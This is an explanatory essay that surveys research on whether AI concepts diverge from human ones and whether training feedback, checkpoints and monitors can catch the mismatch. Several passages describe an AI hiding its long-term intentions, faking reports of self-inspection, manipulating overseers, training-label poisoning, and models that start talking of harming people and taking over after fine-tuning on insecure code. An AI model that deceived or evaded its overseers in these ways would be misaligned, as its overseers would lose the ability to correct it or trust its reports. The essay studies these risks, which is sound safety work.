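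Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible, and they don't estimate how much more an explanation would require. They also offer some hope, using a thought experiment in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the code and a computer to run it on. Working out the rules in that code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With a running copy to examine, people might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. So understanding a finished model could be much easier than discovering what it knows. A few years would still be too slow for a company that replaces its models every few months.

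### The concepts that are hardest to check

Yudkowsky orders concepts from predictive ones, to those about action, to those that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as values. These are kinds of concept, not stages in time. But developers often build a predictor first and then turn it into an agent, so if he is right, they would meet the well-matched predictive concepts first. Those are also the easiest to check, so the early results would be reassuring.

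It is hard to say which concepts depend on the thinker. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* offered "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't. Someone else disagreed about marriage, since after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple were never married, while others would say that they were. Another commenter asked what was so reflective about human values, given that an outsider can describe what a species of animal values. One answer was that much of what people want concerns their own feelings and their control over their own future, whereas a robot that only wants less blue in the world needs to think about itself only if it is blue.

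Another commenter asked whether two people would have the same problem with each other, since no two brains are alike. Others replied that human brains share roughly the same design, while an AI would differ in its design, senses and ways of acting. That seems right, but it makes the mismatch a matter of degree, and there is no agreed way to tell how much difference is too much.

A better objection is that a person could probably learn what an intelligent alien species values, and what it finds easy to understand, without using any of the mental machinery people use on themselves. An AI could learn about us the same way. The remaining danger is that it knows our concepts but doesn't act on them, which tests of its knowledge would not reveal.

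Wentworth describes what would happen if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed. An AI's concepts would keep getting more alien as it became more powerful. A clever enough AI would also realise that its goals and ours would inevitably diverge, which would give it a reason to hide its long-term intentions. The mismatch would then be hardest to see when it was largest. He calls this story oversimplified, and it applies only to AI systems that pursue goals of their own over long periods.

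A change of training method could also break a trend that developers rely on. Human concepts help a model imitate human text, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task, whether or not it uses concepts people would recognise. If the concepts of imitation-trained models had moved closer to ours over five generations, researchers would have little reason to expect the same of a sixth generation that learned mostly by trial and error. The break may not be sharp, because the model usually starts with concepts learned from human text. Larger changes are also possible. In 2024 Wentworth's median guess was that AI was one advance away from systems that would take off, an advance on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Evidence about today's networks might not apply to systems built after such an advance.

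### Problems trained out of sight

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth worries most about training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He accepts that this fixes some problems, but argues that people consistently overlook certain kinds of mistake, so training favours behaviour whose mistakes are of those kinds. He expects this even in weak systems, because the AI doesn't need to be clever or intend to deceive.

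This directly challenges the hope that clumsy failures will come before subtle ones. People notice clumsy failures and train them away. After years of this, a developer may have a model with few visible faults and not know whether the remaining faults are rare or well hidden.

People may also be unable to recognise a danger even when someone points it out. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with somebody who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees his enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks strange to him but no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. An AI adviser could tell him that the powder will explode. If a second adviser says the ceremony lets people see distant places, the lord has no easy way of telling which is right. Letting them argue wouldn't help much, because he lacks the background to judge the arguments.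 He could try the recipe, but that would mean mixing explosives in his yard on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

An overseer in the lord's position can't write a test case for the danger. Hiring experts replaces this problem with the problem of choosing the experts, and people who know nothing about a subject are bad at telling good experts from bad ones.

Some goals are hard to test. Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano, in which Bob is deciding whether to vote for Alice. Trial and error can show what will persuade Bob to vote for her, but not whether he should, given the kind of society he wants. Similarly, the police can easily measure reported crime, but a system that reduces reports may not be reducing crime. For a while people can notice these problems and choose better measures. Christiano worries that the systems will eventually become too complicated for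 this, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In this story the mismatch grows gradually, and people still fail to correct it.

Organisations often reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth argues that this is because the human species is hard to wipe out with 20th-century capabilities. A commenter on the essay suggested another reason: badly run organisations usually collapse before their problems threaten everyone else, because companies lose customers, governments lose elections and courts step in. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second is encouraging only if AI systems compete in the same way and if customers, voters and courts can see what is wrong with them.

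Wentworth's examples show that feedback can fail in several ways, but not how often it fails. He chose cases where it failed, and a similar list of cases where it worked would be very long.

### Does worst-case planning predict the worst case?

A mismatch doesn't have to appear for researchers to plan for it. The clearest example is the game Christiano and colleagues use to test training methods against possible failures. One player, the builder, proposes a method, and the other, the breaker, looks for a way it could fail. Once the breaker has described a situation, the builder says what reporter training should produce in it, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the situation contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If these arguments fail, the builder has to propose a new method.

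In one round, the builder penalises reporters that take a lot of computation. To answer even a simple question, the human simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the video. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, so it should be faster. The breaker then imagines a predictor with ten trillion variables, where the direct translator has to combine a great many of them to look up an answer. The training questions, meanwhile, are fairly easy for a simulated person. The direct translator is now slower, so the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the ones before it, because a clever choice of training questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed.

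The breaker can only use a disaster in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases don't count.

How likely a scenario is hardly matters in the game. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. They expect real AI systems to be much messier, but because this kind of reasoning is possible, the training method has to handle it "regardless of how likely that is".

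Their reasons for working this way are mostly practical. They can try many training methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and simple imaginary cases are easier to understand than real networks. They can also study problems that current systems are too weak to show. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly argues that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. Someone could accept all these reasons and still believe that AI concepts will turn out almost exactly like ours.

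Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress on it within a year. Neither number is an estimate of how likely the worst case is.

The likelihood of the bad case does matter when someone has to decide how to use the results. Under the game's rules, a single failure is enough to reject a method, even one that would work in every system anyone is likely to build. That is reasonable when looking for a perfect method, but it would be a strange way to choose between two imperfect ones for a nearly finished model. Christiano and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also describe what a "best guess" approach could take from their ideas, and they think developers would learn what to measure and where to expect trouble even from an unsuccessful search.

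Other uses of worst-case thinking are forecasts, and people often confuse them with the research method. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes them by how people should respond when somebody calls their scenario far-fetched. A person who thinks an AI is searching for ways to beat its overseers should insist that the scenario will happen, because that search selects for it. A person who thinks most of the models that training could produce are bad should argue about the proportion. But a person who assumes the worst to find a general solution can agree that the scenario is far-fetched.

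Having many unlikely scenarios can also make it likely that at least one will happen, so it isn't enough to dismiss them one at a time. The essay's example is a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons the labels. Its author thinks this is improbable, but that there are probably a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent scenarios each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Nobody knows whether 1% is close to right.

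### Should effort go to the worlds where feedback fails?

Wentworth's advice to focus on worlds where trial and error fails is about priorities, so it could be sound even if those worlds are quite unlikely. It rests on the assumption that we would probably survive in the other worlds without extra help.

Several commenters replied that feedback can work to varying degrees. Worlds may also vary in difficulty, with some threshold we have to pass to survive. RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and it might be enough to get us past the threshold in a moderately difficult world. If so, it would be a mistake to rule it out because it fails in the hardest worlds. Another commenter pointed out that technical progress usually comes from trial and error, so we should expect research without it to achieve less. Even if the hard worlds matter more, we may be able to do less about them.

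Wentworth answered that companies will use trial and error whether or not safety researchers help. Customers complain, engineers fix what they notice, and training away bad examples is one of the easiest fixes. Extra research on these methods would make a difference only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short, which he thought unlikely enough to ignore.

His argument therefore depends on how the possible worlds are distributed, and he offered no evidence about that. A simple model in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a different answer. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as research progresses. The curve is steepest at 50%, where a small amount of progress raises the chance about 25 times as much as it would at 1% or 99%. On this model, a person who expects things to go well should look for worlds somewhat worse than expected, and a person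 who expects disaster should look for somewhat better ones. Neither should spend much time on almost hopeless worlds.

The practical disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to work on is one of the main ways forward, and he values research on the insides of neural networks for this reason. The ELK problem, for example, concerns a failure nobody can observe, but it is stated precisely enough that people can propose solutions and test them against imaginary cases within days.

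In 2025 Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disputed Wentworth's stronger claim that careful trial and error certainly can't produce a fully corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen* introduces him as someone who considers corrigibility the most plausible way to reach superintelligence without losing control of it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* he says that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doubts that anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

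Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, a language model with about 10 trillion parameters that runs as thousands of cooperating copies. He compares it to a thousand fast-thinking people with an IQ of 150. Its developers trained it on a huge number of examples of corrigible behaviour. Three people checked each example, but some are still wrong, so Yunna's concept of corrigibility is slightly wrong too. That concept matches ours in situations like the training examples but might fail badly elsewhere. Specialists study Yunna's internals, security staff set traps for it, and it answers to one unusually wise and cautious person.

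He then describes ways feedback could fail. An idea might spread among the copies and suddenly make all of them more capable. Yunna might learn to produce text about how corrigible it is, and so manipulate people without representing this as manipulation. Or the developers might ask it to help them work out what corrigibility means, and find that they had rewarded it for being persuasive.

Harms groups these dangers into three and gives rough, deliberately high estimates of how likely each is to end in doom. The highest is 70%, for confusion about what corrigibility is, followed by 50% for deception and hidden problems and 25% for jumps in capability. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 11%. If the same situations tended to produce all three failures, that chance could be as high as 30%, and if the failures were spread out as widely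 as possible, it could be zero. The 11% figure also assumes a developer far more careful than most, and Harms presents it as thinking out loud.

Wentworth replied in the comments that Harms had moved too quickly from behaviour that people call corrigible to an AI that is even roughly corrigible inside. Harms expected Yunna to search its own mind for signs of scheming and report them. Training can reward reports that sound like the result of such a search, but it can't directly reward the search, and faking the reports may well be easier than searching. Wentworth noted that people and current models already settle on an answer and then invent a story about how they reached it.

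Harms compares judging an AI's motives to judging whether a student knows algebra. A student who solves some equations might be cheating, or might have picked up a few tricks that won't work on harder problems. But the teacher can check for cheating, set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each of these gives some evidence, and at some point it is reasonable to say that the student knows algebra. Harms thinks behavior can reveal motives in the same way. For example, when a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, we learn something about what it wants. He admits that an AI, unlike the beaver, might know it is being watched, so he suggests running small groups of copies in settings where they seem to be unobserved. He also points out that researchers can already run crude checks on what happens inside a network.

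Wentworth thinks this way of using evidence mostly fails in practice. When people can't observe what they want to know about, they observe something else, and they are usually wrong about how the two are connected. He thinks they are then as likely to change their minds in the wrong direction as in the right one, and would do better to ignore the observation. He says some fields do make progress on problems like this, often because enough customers can recognise a bad product, but fields without such a check mostly make no progress or pretend to make it.

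That seems too strong as a general rule, since doctors and engineers learn much from indirect measurements. But they usually learned what those measurements mean from cases where they could also observe the thing directly, such as an operation that confirmed what a scan had shown. For AI concepts, someone would have to create such cases deliberately, by taking a model with a known mismatch and checking whether the proposed tests detect it.

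## Do concepts change in small steps or in jumps while a network trains?

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it trains, so researchers can check to some extent whether its concepts change in small steps or in jumps. Comparing checkpoints shows how quickly a change happened and whether the network's behaviour and internal activity changed together. Often they do not change together, and a sudden change in behaviour can follow a long, gradual internal change.

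### How a test can produce a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. If abilities can appear this way, perhaps mismatches between AI and human concepts can too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power of 20.

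| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column shows a model making fewer and fewer mistakes. In the right-hand column, the same model rarely succeeds at the task at first but usually does later. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 70% of tokens right will write a perfect answer about once in 1,250 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability.

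Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models' accuracy on four-digit addition seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When the test had many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also created apparent jumps by changing how they scored simple image networks. The networks improved smoothly at reproducing pictures, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error was below a cutoff.

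But the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm. Suppose a theft takes 20 steps, and a single mistake sets off the alarm. Even if the thief improves smoothly from 90% to 99% on each step, the chance of pulling off the theft rises from one in eight to four in five. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about, and that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

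Their argument suggests that developers could see such a jump coming by measuring the steps as well as the whole task. That works for addition because anyone can check each digit. To count small errors in an AI's concept of "safe", developers would need to know the right answers in the cases that people find hard to judge.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps also remain after the scoring is changed. One reason is that results can depend on random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models to add, using different seeds, and tested them on longer sums. Models of a given size often fell into two groups, one good and one bad. Anyone who trains a single model of each size may therefore see a smooth trend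 or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. If concepts vary in the same way, a developer could check one model carefully, then train another by the same method and get a different concept.

### Progress that the scores don't show

These studies compare separate, finished models. Other researchers have followed a single network through training, starting with tasks simple enough to understand completely.

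*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a partly correct concept does not improve accuracy. The network is given a random string of ones and zeros and must output whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. If three of 50 positions are secret, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that has found only two of the three does no better than guessing, because the digit in the third position changes the answer half the time.

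Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the training updates slightly favour the secret positions from the start, and that this advantage builds up while the error barely changes. In one idealised version, the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%, when guessing would give 50%. The experiments also suggest that the networks weren't just searching at random until they got lucky. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of the networks did in a million training runs. The time each network took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and hardly at all on the particular examples it saw.

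On the same task, error in two of the network designs fell steadily from the start, without a plateau, so how abrupt the learning looked depended partly on the network's design.

A better-known example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the other pairs right too.

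Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network did this. It turned each number into an angle and added two numbers by rotating around a circle, using five frequencies. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

This gave them two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. One keeps only the five frequencies, to show how well the rotation method works alone, and the other removes them, to show how well the network does without them. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, then removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped during this removal, after the network had already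 learned the rotation method.

The memorised answers and the rotation method give the same results on every training pair, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every question people can check. The training examples therefore couldn't favour either method, but weight decay favoured the rotation method, and without a pressure of this kind the networks didn't grok at all. This gives some support to the hope that training can select between two solutions with the same score. Here it selected the one people wanted, but nobody has shown that it would also select an honest reporter.

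An unwanted concept could also develop this way, growing for a long time alongside a good one that still determined most of the network's answers, then taking over quickly once the good one weakened.

### Following features through a language model's training

A language model learns thousands of things at once, and nobody can work out its whole mechanism as Nanda and colleagues did for a small network. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that appear when the text contains something recognisable, such as a plural noun. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues followed features in two models from the open-source Pythia family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 32 checkpoints using a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity at every checkpoint with one shared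 list of features. Each feature has a separate strength and direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can see when it appears, changes direction or fades.

For roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Then most of the features began to form, some gradually and others abruptly. Their directions turned so sharply at this stage that the new ones had almost nothing in common with the old ones. After that, the directions turned slowly, and most features lasted for a large part of training.

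*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and Sikimić, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two small Pythia models. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

This is fairly good news for gradual correction. Features change most while the model can hardly write a sentence, and a developer who examined it a tenth of the way through training would recognise many of its final features. But Ge and colleagues also found that more complex features tended to appear later, although the correlation was modest (0.31, in a sample of 100). Concepts such as consent and deception are presumably among the complex ones.

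They also couldn't tell exactly how fast the later changes were, because their last eight checkpoints were nearly 14,000 steps apart. A feature that formed in 100 steps could look much like one that took 10,000.

Crosscoders are also weak at detecting whether a concept's boundary moved. For each piece of text, a crosscoder calculates one activation per feature and uses it for all the checkpoints, so the feature responds to much the same texts throughout. If a model's concept of theft gradually stopped covering small thefts, the crosscoder would either show one feature fading and a similar one growing, or miss the change. Ge and colleagues found a few features with similar meanings that responded to slightly different texts, but their results are much stronger evidence of when features appear than of whether those features keep the same boundaries.

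*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) focused on one grammatical skill, making verbs agree with their subjects. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, out of 286 billion in total, the accuracy of a Pythia model with a billion parameters rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. The jump happened in stages, as the model could handle irregular plurals by about a billion tokens and sentences with a distracting clause later.

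Many of the early features were crude. One responded to the letters "man" both as a word and in "manned aircraft". Of its total effect on the task across three checkpoints, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end of training, so a feature can lose its importance and regain it. Features that responded to plural words for people, such as "students", became important only at 4 billion tokens.

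Bayazit and colleagues also studied OLMo, another open model. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. A developer who watched only the test score would have seen almost no change during about 99% of training.

Averages can hide jumps as well as slow changes. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts, each of which matters for a thousandth of the text, and each switches from useless to perfect all at once, but at different times. The average score would rise by a thousandth at a time and look smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found something like this in arithmetic and English. The overall loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell smoothly, but when they split it up, there were groups of similar examples on which the model had improved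 suddenly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already suggested that a smooth loss curve might hide many such changes.

Some of the evidence Shah and colleagues cite for smooth progress is an average over 17 tasks, so it can't show whether any particular concept changed in small steps.

### Sudden misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Some of the most worrying changes happen after pretraining, during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to talk about harming people and taking over the world.

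In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. They had another AI model score the answers and measured misalignment as the difference between the two copies' scores.

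In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then grew sharply. By step 8, the model had seen about 1,000 examples of insecure code (128 per step) and acquired 93% of the coding skill, with no visible effect on other subjects. Across the seven runs that went wrong, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in random seed had their last safe checkpoints at steps 12 and 24.

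The misalignment may have started a little earlier than this. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference between the copies was not statistically significant, and a test with 720 answers per copy can miss a small difference. Other signs may also appear earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch, who found that changes in a model's style and persona peaked before its alignment got worse.

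Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tried the same training on a small model first would probably have seen nothing wrong. The size at which misalignment appears also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an experiment with medical data in which a model with 32 billion parameters had a misalignment rate of about 42%, compared with 0–9% for one with 8 billion. Small models are therefore harder to rely on for an early warning, even if the change within each training run is fairly gradual.

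It isn't clear that the models' concepts change much in these experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Giordani and colleagues, who found that the internal activity behind the bad answers lies close to a direction the original model already used to represent alignment. If that's right, the model may still have roughly the same concept of harm, and fine-tuning changes what the model does with it, which would make the problem a wrong goal rather than a wrong concept boundary. It could also explain why so little training has such broad effects, since a small shift along one existing direction would affect answers on many subjects.

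*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on even this much. In its experiments, narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth whether alignment was improving or worsening, and no repeatable internal jump consistently predicted misaligned behaviour.

### Did anyone predict a change before it happened?

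Nanda and colleagues could calculate their measures only after they had worked out how the finished network did addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, reports that researchers usually analyse a finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues similarly chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps that had already happened. These studies show that something was building up before behaviour changed, but a developer watching at the time might not have known where to look.

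*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress without requiring knowledge of the task's structure. These measures are harder to interpret than ones designed for a single task. Developers could learn that a network was changing but not what it was changing into, so they might not know whether to stop training.

A measure that works on one task may also give very little warning on another. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even), and adapted existing measures to this task. The measure that keeps just the important frequencies began to improve only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before performance on new examples did. In the run they describe in most detail, the network took about 9,600 epochs to reach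 95% accuracy. Another measure changed only when performance did.

They then copied the network at many points during the long plateau, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy, and let it go on training as before. Early in the plateau, these changes had no consistent effect on when the copy succeeded on new examples. From about epoch 5,000 in the same run, raising the weight decay reliably made the copy succeed sooner and lowering it caused a delay, even though accuracy was still at chance. They tested nearly 240,000 copies in all and found the same pattern in two other tasks.

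So the network had changed thousands of epochs before its behaviour did. But Lin and Wang found this by training every copy until it succeeded and analysing only the runs that showed grokking clearly. A developer who didn't want the network to succeed couldn't use the method as a warning.

The experiment also suggests that the best time for a correction may be before a mismatch is visible. Early disturbances often led to final weights quite different from the original network's, while later ones mostly changed only the timing. The researchers compared the networks at the same accuracy, so the different weights didn't necessarily mean different concepts.

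Some predictions about grokking have proved correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which memorised answers compete with a general method, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. The theory predicted that a network could also "ungrok", losing its general method and going back to memorising, and experiments confirmed this. The timing is harder to predict, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists as an open question whether anyone can use a task and a network's design to predict how long grokking will take.

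The order of events may be easier to predict. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), networks with different random seeds went through the same sequence of stages, some with sharp transitions and some without. A developer who had trained one of these networks would have a good idea of what the next would learn first. Stecher and colleagues also used activity from the start of training to predict which features would become part of a long-lasting core, and were right in four cases out of five. They already had the finished models, but the prediction used only early information.

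Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to forecasting emergent misalignment. They recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. Developers could use such predictions to decide which subjects to check first. But building the predictor requires examples of models that have already gone wrong, and it may not work for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

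Catching a change just after it happens might be enough if developers can stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this, built from seven internal directions related to alignment. On 468 checkpoints from types of training data it had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the misaligned ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. It may need recalibrating for new models or training methods. The researchers chose the seven directions knowing what kind of trouble to expect, so the monitor could miss a concept that shifts in some other direction.

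## Do AI concepts move closer to human ones or further away as systems improve?

Checkpoints show how one network's concepts form. To see whether concepts become more or less like human ones as systems improve, researchers have to compare weaker systems with stronger ones. The best-known guess about the result is a curve Chris Olah uses, which Evan Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

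The curve shows how easily people can understand the insides of models of increasing strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because anyone can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Models then become easier to understand until about human level, and harder after that.

Olah thinks the dip occurs because these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Better models can express them fully. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to understand than the weaker AlexNet. He expects that beyond human level, concepts will stay crisp but become alien.

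If he is right, mismatches would be harder to correct gradually. Developers would see their models become easier to understand with each generation, but the trend would reverse at about the point where mistakes become dangerous. Even a slow reversal could surprise anyone who had extrapolated from earlier models. Hubinger is more hopeful about the reversal. He thinks understanding declines only because the overseer is an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI help might keep up.

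### Does the valley exist for language models?

Olah's examples were image networks. *Is the valley of confused abstractions real* reopens the question of whether the curve also applies to language models. Its author had assumed that it did, with models about as strong as GPT-2 near the bottom of the valley, but after a brief exchange with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described their own view as "quite confused".

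There is some evidence that AI concepts move closer to human ones within a single training run. In the Pythia model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, crude features, such as one for the letters "man", appeared before clearer ones. But this evidence covers only one grammatical skill in one model, and the "man" feature later became important again.

A fair test would compare models of several sizes, trained on the same text, and measure how well people can predict when each model's features respond. Researchers would have to sample the features at random, because a larger model has more of them and it is always possible to find some clear ones to show.

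The far end of the curve, where systems exceed human level, matters more for safety than the valley. It is also easier to study, because researchers can measure how closely a system's answers, expectations and mistakes resemble those of people. This resemblance is an imperfect proxy for how easily people can understand a system's concepts, which is what Olah's curve describes, since an alien concept could be easy to understand once explained. But if concepts become alien above human level, resemblance to people should fall there too.

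### Judgements are getting closer, slowly

The broadest evidence that AI systems are moving closer to human concepts comes from *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover moral judgement, cause and effect, other people's thoughts and the behaviour of physical objects. Many questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer, so models score well by answering as people do.

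The main score is R², the square of the correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the items in an experiment. An R² of 1 means that a straight line through the model's answers predicts the human averages perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. These are the best scores, averaged over experiments:

| Material | Best model | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|
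| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The reliability figure shows how well people predict other people. Wu and colleagues randomly split an experiment's participants into two halves, compared the halves' answers, and repeated this 100 times. They then adjusted the result upwards, because half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group. A model's R² means little without this comparison, because if people's answers were mostly noise, even a perfect model of human judgement would get a low score.

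The table probably exaggerates the gap a little, because both halves took part in the same study. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with a mean R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments, so it was still clearly further from the original participants than the new participants were.

Larger models judge blame more as people do. Among models with published weights, the correlation between size and R² was 0.81 for text. Newer models also match people more closely, but mostly because they are larger. Once the researchers accounted for size, release date made no significant difference for text or images and only a small one for video. Scores on maths, science and coding tests rose much faster over the same period, so a model can become far better at solving problems while those judgements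 become only slightly more like ours.

The last part of Olah's curve suggests that the best models may differ from people because they reason better. Wu and colleagues looked for this in the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures. People got 79% right and Gemini got 73%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini's answers were more human-like in the experiments where its accuracy compared well with people's, so there was no sign of a downturn. But 11 experiments is very few, and Gemini wasn't clearly better than people overall, so we can conclude little about what happens above human level.

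Another worry is that the papers may have been in the models' training data. Gemini could name the source of 29 of 175 experiments from the materials alone, but its recall of a paper was not significantly related to how well it matched people.

R² can also miss the kind of mismatch that matters most here, a difference in where a concept's boundary lies. Suppose people give three characters in a story blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and a model gives them 60, 70 and 80. Plotted against each other, the two sets of ratings form a straight line, so R² is a perfect 1. But if a rating above 55 means a character deserves punishment, one character deserves it by people's ratings and all three do by the model's.

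Wu and colleagues have a second measure that would detect this, because it compares the whole spread of answers. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The best model scores 0.10 on text, compared with 0.05 between groups of people. But they get a model's spread by asking it to state how the responses would be distributed. This is very close to asking it to predict people, and a human simulator would be excellent at that.

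### Word prediction moves away

The best evidence of AI systems moving away from us comes from reading. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, based on the words before it:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | previous words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. People take longer to read words they don't expect. If a model's expectations are similar to theirs, its surprisal should help predict how long they spend on each word.

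In early studies, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting people's reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite. It tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, on the reading times of 181 people reading stories and 10 reading newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model predicted reading times worse than the one before it.

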